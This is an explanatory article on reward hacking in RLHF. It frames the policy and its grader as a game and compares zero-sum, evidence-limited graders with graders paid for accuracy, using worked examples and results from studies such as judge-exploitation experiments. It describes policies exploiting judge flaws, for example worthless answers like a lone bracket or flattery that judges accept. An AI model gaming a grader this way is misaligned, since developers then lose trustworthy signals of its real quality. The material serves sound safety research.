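# Whether games between a policy and its reward model should be zero-sum

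## The policy, the grader and what an unexploitable reward means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A grader scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader's score stands in for the gold reward, which is what the developers care about but usually cannot observe during training. Because the two differ, a policy can raise the grader's score while the gold reward stalls or falls. This is usually called reward hacking.

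Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, set out the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first fit a reference policy to example answers. They then fit a reward model, usually to pairs of answers between which people have stated a preference. Last, they train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. In many recent pipelines the grader is a second language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict (a judge), or a verifier that compares the answer with a known solution. Below, "grader" refers to all of these, since the policy's situation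 is the same in each case.

### An example with three answers

The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. One prompt has three possible answers: Right, which is correct; Partial, which is partly correct; and Trick, which is persuasive but worthless.

| Answer | Gold reward | Starting grader's score | Reference policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
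| Partial | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Trick | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The reference policy earns a gold reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. A policy that maximises the starting grader's score, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, always gives Trick. The grader's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.9, and the gold reward drops to 0.

The KL penalty reduces the fall in gold reward but doesn't produce a gain. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(score/β). At β = 1 the probabilities barely change from π₀, and the gold reward is 0.617. At β = 0.1 the policy gives Trick more than half the time, and the gold reward is 0.44. With these numbers, no value of β raises the gold reward above 0.62, so the penalty protects the policy only to the extent that it keeps training from changing it.

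### Why a fixed grader gets exploited

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus a bias term plus noise. The bias term covers features the judge rewards too much, such as length, flattery or an answer's claims about its own quality. Training raises the total score without being able to separate these parts. In this model, reward hacking is the phase in which training keeps raising the bias while the gold reward no longer grows.

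A bias does harm only if the policy comes across it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, including a lone opening bracket and the bare words "Thought process:". For each kind, they measured before training how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it, and they called the product of these two rates its exposure. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only 6 of those 12 runs.

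All 12 runs used hard problems. The training algorithm rewards an answer according to how it compares with the seven others sampled for the same prompt. On a hard prompt, an accepted fake may be the only success in its group, so each one pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy prompts. The evidence is partly artificial because Lyu and colleagues planted the fakes through fine-tuning, since the policy almost never produced them by itself, and knew in advance which patterns to look for. A larger policy may find other patterns.

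Exploitation also occurs without planted flaws. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the true solutions only for measurement. On held-out problems, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, so the reward curve alone could not have shown when to stop training. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. With an exact answer checker as the reward, the same policy reached about 77% accuracy.

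The pattern also appears outside language models. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies on imperfect rewards in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the score was average vehicle speed and the gold reward was short commutes. The policy learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely and the cars on the ramps never moved. In all five environments, training with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy produced a lower gold reward than the starting policy had earned. For their language model, the gold reward, approximated by a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

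*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a scoring network more training before freezing it made no difference. The policy still exploited it within a few hundred updates, unless the experimenters kept retraining it on the policy's own recent outputs. But Gauthier and colleagues show that with retraining, the policy's exploits can enter the grader's training data and reinforce the errors that gave them high scores.

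### The grader as a player

Once the grader changes in response to the policy, the two form a game. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. Suppose the grader in the example can use either its starting scores or a stricter set, which gives Right 0.7, Partial 0.5 and Trick 0.4. The policy's payoff is the score it receives. For now, the grader has an accuracy payoff, which is minus the squared difference between the score and the gold reward. Each cell of the table gives the policy's payoff and then the grader's.

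| Policy's answer | Starting scores | Stricter scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8, −0.04 | 0.7, −0.09 |
| Partial | 0.5, −0.01 | 0.5, −0.01 |
| Trick | 0.9, −0.81 | 0.4, −0.16 |

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given what the other player does. The policy's best response is Trick under the starting scores and Right under the stricter scores. The grader's best response to Trick is the stricter scores. Its best response to a policy that always gives Right is the starting scores, which put Right closer to its true value of 1.

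This is a general-sum game, meaning the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Both players gain if the policy moves from Trick to Right under the stricter scores, but if it moves from Right to Trick under the starting scores, the policy gains and the grader loses. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Replacing the grader's payoff in every cell with the negative of the policy's score would make this game zero-sum.

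A constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change how that player's strategies compare. Kenton and colleagues use this form when they give one player a payoff of r and its opponent 1 − r. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), converts games in which the payoff is the probability that people prefer one answer to another into zero-sum games by subtracting one half from each player's payoff.

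A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The table as printed has none in which both players stick to a single choice. If the policy gives Trick, the grader does best with the stricter scores, and the policy's best response to those is Right. If the policy gives Right, the grader does best with the starting scores, and the policy's best response to those is Trick. In equilibrium, both players randomise. The grader uses its starting scores with probability 3/4 and the stricter scores otherwise, while the policy gives Trick with probability 1/14 and Right otherwise. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so a little reward hacking remains.

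With the zero-sum payoff, the cycle disappears. The stricter scores never leave the grader worse off and usually leave it better off, so it uses them, and the policy gives Right. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also called a saddle point, because the policy maximises the same quantity that the grader minimises. The good outcome here depends heavily on the table, which gives the grader no way to score Right below the other answers.

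In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, anticipating the follower's best response. If the grader leads and must commit to one column, it chooses the stricter scores, because its payoff is −0.09 when the policy answers them with Right and −0.81 when the policy answers the starting scores with Trick. If the policy leads, it commits to Right, because the grader then replies with the starting scores, which give the policy a reward of 0.8. The policy behaves perfectly in both cases, but when it leads, the grader ends up with the exploitable scores.

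Researchers disagree about who leads in RLHF. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer of the reward as the leader, because assigning a reward function to a learner is a commitment to which the trained policy is the best response. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader, because its outputs determine the data from which the grader then learns. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the training set-up. The grader leads if it is frozen and follows if developers retrain it on each new batch of answers.

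### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a grader robust may mean that it scores the policy's current answers accurately, that the present policy is not exploiting it, or that no policy could exploit it once it is frozen. Here, "unexploitable" refers to the third property. A grader can have any one of these properties without the others.

If a policy always gives Right, the starting grader's scores are off by only 0.2 and the policy isn't exploiting the grader. But a new policy trained on that grader learns to give Trick. The stricter grader is less accurate on Right, but no policy can exploit it.

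Lyu and colleagues found both gaps in practice. Of 174,760 answers sampled from their policy before any planting, 19 belonged to one of the 14 worthless kinds, and the runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. One of those runs used a judge that accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, but the judge looked safe because the policy hardly ever tried the bracket. They also compared that judge with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate before training, at 0.979 against 0.933, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in one of three. Three runs per judge are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they are enough to show that an accurate judge is not necessarily safe.

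A grader is weakly unexploitable if every policy that maximises its score earns at least as much gold reward as the reference policy, and strongly unexploitable if every such policy earns the highest possible gold reward. Both definitions cover every maximising policy because several policies can tie for the highest score. For example, if a grader gives all answers the same score, every policy gets the maximum score, including one that always gives Trick, so the grader meets neither definition.

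Laidlaw and colleagues define the negation of the weak form. They call a proxy reward hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The definition applies only if the proxy correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's own behaviour. The starting grader in the example narrowly fails this condition, with a correlation of about −0.05, because the 10% of Trick answers cancel the benefit of correctly ranking Right above Partial.

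In the example, the weak and strong forms happen to coincide. Partial is worth 0.6 and the reference policy earns 0.62, so a grader passes the weak form only if it ranks Right strictly first. If the reference policy had given Partial 60% of the time and Trick 20%, it would have earned 0.56, and a grader that ranked Partial first would pass the weak form and fail the strong one. The weak form is measured against the reference policy, so it is easier to satisfy when that policy is poor.

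*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an older and much stronger definition, in which two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The stricter grader does not meet this definition, because it scores an even mixture of Right and Trick at 0.55 and Partial at 0.5, whereas the gold rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them is constant.

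They set the bar so high because real training rarely reaches an optimum, so a guarantee about optimal policies may not cover the policy that a developer actually gets. That is a fair objection to both the weak and the strong form. But a standard that rejects the stricter grader and passes one that gives everything the same score helps little in choosing a grader. The comparison with maximising policies is more useful.

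### Freezing the grader and training a fresh policy

To test whether a grader meets this definition, researchers can freeze it and train a fresh policy, one that had no part in the grader's training, on its scores alone. They can then compare the fresh policy's gold reward with the reference policy's for the weak form, or with the best attainable gold reward for the strong form.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on reward models learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. On one task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run, giving the original policy more training between rounds of data collection improved that policy but made a fresh policy trained on the resulting reward model do worse. They suggest that the stronger policy filled the comparison data with good running, so the reward model learned little about the bad running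 that every new policy starts with.

In a second task, a small grid with two rooms, the original policy seldom left one room, so the reward model had hardly any data on the other and sometimes gave spuriously high scores there. When the reward model was a single network, some fresh policies did substantially better than the original, and nearly as many did substantially worse. When it was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with either reward model, so evaluating only them would not have revealed the difference.

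In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier to decide yes-or-no questions using messages from a prover. They argue that the verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure, since it may have learned to spot some quirk in its partner's messages instead of checking them. So they froze the verifier and kept training the prover, and in a separate attack they optimised the messages directly for acceptance. On two toy tasks, verifiers trained against a prover that argued for "yes" whatever the truth kept a precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) of 0.99 or 1, while the precision of verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover fell to 0.

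This test can prove that a grader is exploitable, but not that it is unexploitable. Anil and colleagues concede that there may be false proofs that their verifier would accept but that are hard to find. The exposure result of Lyu and colleagues adds to this concern, because a fresh policy that never produces a flawed answer will never learn that the grader rewards it. A serious test therefore needs several starting points, and ideally a stronger policy than the one the grader trained with. It also needs the gold reward at the final step, which is why these experiments use simulators and tasks with checkable answers.

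### What to pay the grader

The stricter scores in the example pass the test in both forms, but only because someone who knew the gold rewards wrote them down. In practice, we need a payoff that would lead a grader to such scores through training. If the grader's payoff is the negative of the policy's, over-rewarding a Trick lowers the grader's payoff, but so does rewarding a Right fairly. Advocates of this payoff therefore restrict the grader to rewards that the evidence still allows, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) do in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

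Other researchers would reward the grader for accuracy, regardless of the policy's score, or for the policy's eventual good behaviour. Some would freeze the grader and have two opposed players argue before it, and some would reward a separate model for finding the grader's mistakes. All of these proposals depend on the gold reward, to different degrees. The question is whether the grader's payoff should be the negative of the policy's, or whether the opposition should be between a different pair of players.

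## The case for a zero-sum grader limited by evidence

The simplest way to set a grader against a policy is to make the grader's payoff the negative of the score it gives. Suppose the grader in the three-answer example may give each answer any score between 0 and 1. Whatever the policy answers, the grader does best by scoring that answer 0. If it left any answer above 0, the policy would switch to that answer, so in every equilibrium Right, Partial and Trick all score 0. All policies then earn the same reward, so always giving Trick and always giving Right are both equilibrium policies.

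The zero-sum payoff led to Right earlier only because the grader had just two score tables to choose from. Without that limit, neither the opposition between the players nor a KL penalty provides information about which answers are good. When every score is 0, only the penalty remains in the policy's objective, so the policy stays at the reference policy and earns 0.62. If the scores have no lower bound, there is no equilibrium, because the grader can always gain by lowering them further.

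Advocates of the zero-sum payoff defend a version in which the grader can choose only reward functions consistent with the designers' evidence about the gold reward. This evidence rules out many reward functions, and the ones that remain form the uncertainty set. If the gold reward is in that set, a policy earns at least as much gold reward as it scores under the most hostile function in the set. Training the policy against a hostile grader raises this guaranteed minimum.

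### Evidence about single answers

The simplest evidence fixes the rewards of some answers and leaves the others free. Suppose the designers know that Right is worth 1 and Partial 0.6, but know nothing about Trick. The grader scores Trick 0, so the policy answers Right. The designers didn't have to discover that Trick is worthless. This is the main attraction of the approach, because designers can't list in advance all the worthless answers that a policy might find.

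The same caution has a drawback when there is less evidence. If the designers know only that Partial is worth 0.6, the grader scores both Right and Trick 0, and the policy always gives Partial. This guarantees 0.6, the highest floor available, but the reference policy earns 0.62, so training has made the policy slightly worse. The policy does worse because it stopped giving Right, which was 20% of the reference policy's answers, for lack of evidence. One remedy is to reward the policy for its gain over the reference policy under whichever reward the grader picks. Any shift of probability between answers then risks a loss, so the policy doesn't move from the reference.

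Wrong evidence does more harm than thin evidence. If Trick fooled the annotators and they fixed the three scores at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the grader has no choice left and the policy always gives Trick. The guarantee fails because, like all such guarantees, it requires the gold reward to be in the set the grader chooses from. A later section examines this condition.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

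Developers seldom know the exact value of any answer. They are more likely to have an imperfect score, the proxy, and some reason to think that it usually agrees with the gold reward. Liu and colleagues build their uncertainty set from this kind of evidence. They first rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's own answers. The set then contains every reward function R that meets three conditions under the reference policy:

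- its mean is M
- its standard deviation is V
- its correlation with the proxy is r

The designers choose r based on how much they trust the proxy. M and V don't affect which policy is best, so Liu and colleagues set M to 0 and V to 1. Unlike a grader that can lower each score separately, a grader limited to this set can't lower all the rewards, because the reference policy's average reward must stay at M. If it lowers the reward for one answer, it must raise the reward for another.

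The policy maximises its reward under the worst member of the set:

max over π of min over R in the set of E_π[R]

Liu and colleagues solve the grader's side of this zero-sum game analytically, so they don't need a second network to act as the grader. The first of three steps is to rewrite the policy's average reward as the reference policy's average of L × R, where L is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference policy's. The objective and the three conditions are then all expressed in terms of the reference policy.

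Second, every reward in the set has the form r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × u, where u is any pattern of scores that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The grader's only freedom is the choice of u. Third, the grader picks the u that is most opposed to L. In closed form, with M = 0 and V = 1, the worst reward is

R\* = (L − λ₁ · proxy − λ₂) / (2λ₃)

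where the λs are constants that enforce the three conditions and λ₃ is negative. Because of that sign, R\* is lower wherever L is higher. In other words, the grader marks down the answers that the policy gives more often than the reference policy did, after allowing for the proxy's own opinion of them. The set isn't convex, which would normally leave room for false solutions, but the problem amounts to minimising a linear function over the surface of a sphere, and that has only one minimum.

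Substituting R\* back gives the policy's objective. Write G for the policy's average proxy score, which is its gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the reference policy's average of L² minus 1. Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if the gold reward is in the set, then

gold gain ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

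The gold gain is the policy's gold reward minus the reference policy's, measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the designers can count on given the correlation, and the second is the largest loss that the unknown part of the reward could cause. G² is subtracted from the divergence because the proxy already accounts for that part of the change in behaviour.

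A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2 has a guaranteed gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 at r = 0.8. At r = 0.5 the guaranteed gain is 0.5 − 0.87, or about −0.37, so the same policy might be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee changes sign at r ≈ 0.71. The policy's behaviour and proxy score are the same at both values of r, and only the designers' trust in the proxy differs.

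The stricter scores from the three-answer example (0.7, 0.5 and 0.4) have a correlation of 0.91 with the gold reward under the reference policy. With three answers, the three conditions leave two reward functions in the set. One is the gold reward, and the other assigns 1.14 to Right, 0.48 to Partial and 0.55 to Trick. Right has the highest reward under both, so the policy always gives Right. Its guaranteed gain is 0.38 in the original units, equal to its actual gain.

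The starting scores (0.8, 0.5 and 0.9), however, don't correlate positively with the gold reward. If the designers wrongly assume r = 0.5, the best policy under the formula gives Right 60% of the time and Trick 40%. The formula guarantees a gold reward of 0.82 under that assumption, but the policy gets 0.60, less than before training.

### What the bound permits

The bound is positive only when G is larger than √(1 − r²) · √χ². For a policy that always gives the same answer, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving that answer. Right has a probability of 0.2, so χ² is 4, and at r = 0.8 Right's proxy score must be more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average. If the reference policy gave Right once in a million attempts, the score would have to be about 600 standard deviations above the average. The theorem gives no guarantee for an answer that the reference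 policy never gives, because no condition on the set limits how the grader scores that answer.

Smaller steps don't help, because if a policy moves only a tenth of the way towards an answer, G and √χ² both shrink to a tenth, and so does the bound, which keeps its sign. The formula therefore permits either a full shift in a given direction or none. This protects well against a rare trick, but it treats a rare correct solution the same way, and developers often use reinforcement learning on hard problems to find such solutions.

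The earlier method, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Occupancy is how often a policy meets each situation and takes each action in it. When a policy answers a single prompt once, this is its answer probabilities. With the proxy rescaled as above, ORPO maximizes G − √(1 − r²) · √χ², so it optimizes one fixed proxy and penalizes distance from the reference policy. Its objective is positive for exactly the same policies as the max-min bound, so the two methods identify the same changes as safe but select different ones as best. Dividing ORPO's objective by r also gives a lower bound on the gold gain, but a looser one. In the numerical case above, it is 0.19 at r = 0.8, where the max-min bound is 0.2, and −0.45 at r = 0.5, where the max-min bound is −0.37.

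Both methods need the ratio L, which nobody can compute directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish samples of the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and estimate the ratio from its output. Liu and colleagues found that this classifier had barely trained in the original ORPO code. In the traffic environment its loss stayed near 1.4, the loss of a classifier that can't tell the two policies apart. When they gave it many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. Their error bound for the ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

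### Max-min training against ORPO

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five environments: the traffic simulation, a pandemic-policy simulation, blood-glucose control, a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In RLHF, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the gold reward. The table gives the average gold reward over five random seeds, in each environment's own units, followed by the worst-case reward that the formula assigns. The reference policy's worst-case reward is 0 by construction.

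| Environment | Gold: reference | Gold: ORPO | Gold: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training had the better worst case in every environment, often by a very large factor. ORPO earned more gold reward in traffic, tomato and RLHF, while max-min training earned more in glucose and in the pandemic simulation, where ORPO finished below the reference policy. The comparison gives ORPO an advantage, because its penalty strength was chosen using the gold reward. Liu and colleagues point out that developers couldn't do this in practice. They chose r for their own method by its worst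 case.

Part of ORPO's weakness came from its undertrained classifier. Training the classifier longer improved ORPO's worst case in traffic from −19,600 to −13,500, still far behind, but lowered its gold reward from −666 to −799. In tomato, the retrained version had a slightly better worst case than max-min training (−1.09 against −1.37), although the max-min policy less often entered situations the reference policy never met. Liu and colleagues leave those situations out of the worst-case figures, which makes them somewhat generous.

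Every policy in the table has a negative worst-case score, but a policy that maximised the objective would score at least 0, because staying at the reference policy scores 0. Training evidently stopped well short of the optimum that Theorem 1 describes, probably because a few very large ratios dominate the estimate of χ². The max-min policies did improve on the reference policy's gold reward, but Theorem 1 doesn't explain the improvement, because its lower bound for each of them is negative.

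The results also depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the max-min policy earned less gold reward than the reference policy. In traffic, it improved on the reference policy only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. The theory allows for losses when r is too high, because it then overstates the evidence. An r that is too low should be harmless, because the optimal policy for a low correlation is also safe if the real correlation is higher. Yet at r = 0.1, the most cautious setting, the policies did worse than the reference policy in all four environments, which again suggests that the optimisation is at fault.

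A developer can estimate r by obtaining gold rewards for a sample of the reference policy's answers. Liu and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval and using its lower end. If the sample correlation is 0.8, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.67 with 50 labelled answers, and the guaranteed gain of 0.2 in the earlier calculation becomes a possible loss of 0.07. With 200 labelled answers, the lower end is about 0.74 and the guaranteed gain is 0.08. So the method needs a modest number of gold rewards, though none during training.

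More evidence can shrink the set. One variant of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the gold reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights that can't be negative. The policies from this variant had positive worst cases within the smaller set, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, and earned more gold reward than ordinary max-min policies in both. The variant also shows which feature the worst reward relies on, so designers can see where the policy is most exposed. In traffic, that feature was the distance between cars.

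When the evaluation used the gold reward's features, some of which the variant had not seen in training, the variant's worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The ordinary max-min policy, which had assumed less, hardly changed. A designer who chooses a zero-sum payoff therefore still has to decide how much to assume about the reward.

### A grader that compares trusted answers with the policy's

Another way to stop the grader from scoring everything 0 is to give it something to lose by doing so. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the grader's payoff is the gap between its average score for a set of trusted answers and its average score for the policy's answers:

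E_trusted[r(x, y)] − E_π[r(x, y)]

The policy is still trained to get a high score for its own answers. The trusted term doesn't depend on the policy, so the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one. But a grader that scores everything 0 now has a gap of 0, and the grader can do better whenever it can tell trusted answers from the policy's.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them apart from real ones. In 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning applied it to policies that copy an expert. The idea is attractive for RLHF because a reward model trained on old answers becomes unreliable as the policy's answers drift away from them, and new preference labels are expensive. A zero-sum grader can train on the policy's latest answers without anyone labeling them.

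Suppose that in the three-answer example the trusted answers come from the reference policy. If the policy always gives Trick, the grader gives Right and Partial a score of 1 and Trick a score of 0, for a gap of 0.9. The policy then moves towards the other two answers until it gives each answer exactly as often as the reference policy does, when no scores can produce a gap. The scores must also be equal at that point, because otherwise the policy would move to whichever answer scored highest. So in equilibrium the policy imitates the reference policy, with a gold reward of 0.62, and the grader gives every answer the same score, which makes the grader useless once frozen.

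Better examples give a better policy. If the trusted answers were all Right, the policy would always give Right and earn 1. Even then, the grader would not have to learn anything lasting, because giving all three answers equal scores would still be an equilibrium.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* therefore adds a second source of evidence. Its grader must also agree with human preferences between pairs of answers, and the policy has a KL penalty. If preferences fixed the scores of Right at 1 and Partial at 0.6, the policy could do better than the examples. But one in ten of the reference policy's answers is a Trick, so when the policy gives Trick less often than that, the grader can widen the gap between the reference policy's scores and the policy's by scoring Trick higher. In equilibrium it scores Trick 1, the same as Right. The policy gives Right at least 90% of the time, which is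 a good result, but a new policy could satisfy the resulting grader by giving only Trick. The flaw comes from trusting all the reference policy's answers, including the Tricks.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter language models and a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 supplied the trusted answers in place of people. A standard ranking loss replaced the raw gap, so the game was only approximately zero-sum. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in 63.0% of held-out pairs. The adversarial reward model did so in 66.7% after one round and 67.6% after three, although its confidence estimates became less accurate.

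When the experimenters removed the term that tied the grader to human preferences, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the grader was too poor to train a policy. This is direct evidence that much of the grader's accuracy comes from this constraint. The constraint in effect rewards the grader for accuracy, and the next section considers that reward by itself.

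The policies also improved. With direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on ranked pairs of answers, one of the two models scored an average of 2.35 with the ordinary reward model and 2.61 with the adversarial one. Training that model to copy the GPT-4 answers gave 2.18. But these scores come from another learned reward model. GPT-4's judgements and human ratings on 100 prompts also showed improvement, but none of these measures is a gold reward, and nobody froze the final grader and trained a new policy on it.

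*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version without the preference term, replacing the reward model with a network that learned to tell expert answers from the policy's. GPT-2, a small language model trained this way on questions about short passages, learned that answers in the dataset are brief, but its sentences made less sense than those of the untrained model. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the paper reports better results than RLHF from fewer training samples, on a test of 30 prompts. The GPT-2 result is more informative about reward hacking, because the network rewarded whatever separated the two kinds of text, and a difference in length was easier to find than a difference in correctness.

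### A safe policy can leave an unsafe reward

Even when the uncertainty set contains the gold reward and training reaches the equilibrium, the guarantee covers the policy but not the grader. For example, there might be only two answers, A and B, and the evidence might allow only two reward functions, one that gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and one that does the reverse.

If the policy gives A with probability p, the grader picks the reward function that gives the policy the lower expected score, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The policy maximizes this score by choosing p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.5 whichever reward function is the true one. In equilibrium, the grader picks each reward function half the time, so A and B both get an average score of 0.5.

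If we froze that averaged grader and trained a fresh policy on it, every policy would score 0.5. Always giving A and always giving B would both be optimal, though one of them earns a gold reward of 0. A KL penalty would only keep the fresh policy near its starting point. Freezing one of the two original rewards is no better, because the fresh policy would always give the answer that scores higher under that reward, and would earn 0 if the other reward is the true one. No grader built from this set would make a fresh policy settle on the even mixture, because no fixed reward makes the mixture better than both pure answers.

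Liu and colleagues' result has the same limit. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the gold reward of a particular policy. The worst reward, R\*, contains L, so it changes whenever the policy changes, and a developer couldn't save it and use it again. This fits the earlier finding that a scoring network held up only while the experimenters kept retraining it.

The difference disappears if every reward in the set ranks the same answer strictly first, as both do with the stricter scores. Designers can then safely freeze any of these rewards, or any average of them. But if their evidence already identifies the best answer to every prompt, they have little need for an adversary.

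An advocate can reply that developers release policies, not graders, so the guarantee for the policy is what matters. This is reasonable for a single training run whose policy the developer will never train further. It is weaker when developers use one reward model to train several policies, or to continue training an old one, because each new run searches again for answers that the frozen reward model scores too highly.

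## The case for paying the grader for accuracy

A developer who wants to train several policies on one grader needs it to score all of them accurately. The direct approach is to reward the grader for correct scores and ignore how those scores affect the policy. The adversarial experiments suggest the same approach, since removing the term that tied the grader to human preferences left it too poor to train a policy. Rewarding accuracy keeps such a term and removes the adversarial objective. Some conflict remains, because the policy still gains whenever a wrong answer gets a high score.

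### Shared and opposed interests

Anil and colleagues built their prover-verifier game on this payoff. In the game, two networks face a yes-or-no question. The prover, which stands in for the policy, is powerful but untrusted, and it sends a message about the question. The verifier, which stands in for the grader, is weaker but trusted, and it reads the question and the message and gives a verdict. The verifier is rewarded for a correct verdict, and the prover is rewarded for a "yes" whether or not that is correct.

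Suppose the verifier gets 1 for a correct verdict and the prover gets 1 whenever the verifier says "yes". Each cell gives the prover's payoff, then the verifier's.

| True answer | Verdict "yes" | Verdict "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both players want the same verdict when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, their payoffs add up to 1 whatever the verdict, so their interests are opposed. The game as a whole is therefore general-sum. The prover has a reason to send real evidence when it has some, and the verifier has a reason to check it, because a prover without any will send something that looks like real evidence.

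In training, the verifier gives a probability for each verdict, and each player minimises a loss:

verifier's loss = E[−log p(y | x, z)]

prover's loss = E[−log p(1 | x, z)]

Here x is the question, z is the message, y is the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the verifier's probability. When y is 1, the two expressions are the same. When y is 0, a higher probability of "yes" lowers the prover's loss and raises the verifier's.

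The goal comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a strong prover that it can't trust. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no. Because soundness covers every possible prover, it is the yes-or-no counterpart of an unexploitable reward. Completeness rules out verifiers that are sound only because they reject everything, like the unrestricted hostile grader, which scored every answer 0.

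### Who commits first

The outcome depends on both the payoffs and the order in which the prover fixes its strategy, the verifier fixes its strategy, and the particular question arrives. For a neural network, fixing a strategy means fixing its weights. For each of the eight orders, Anil and colleagues ask whether equilibrium between the players is necessary for a sound and complete protocol, and whether it is sufficient.

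| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players together, question | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, both players together | no | no | trivial verifier |
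| Question, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

A verifier that sees the question before choosing its strategy can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question. It then makes no errors without learning to check anything. This trivial verifier rules out half of the orders of play. The "no" under "necessary" looks doubtful for some of them, since a verifier that already makes no errors has no reason to change, but the "no" under "sufficient" is enough to reject them.

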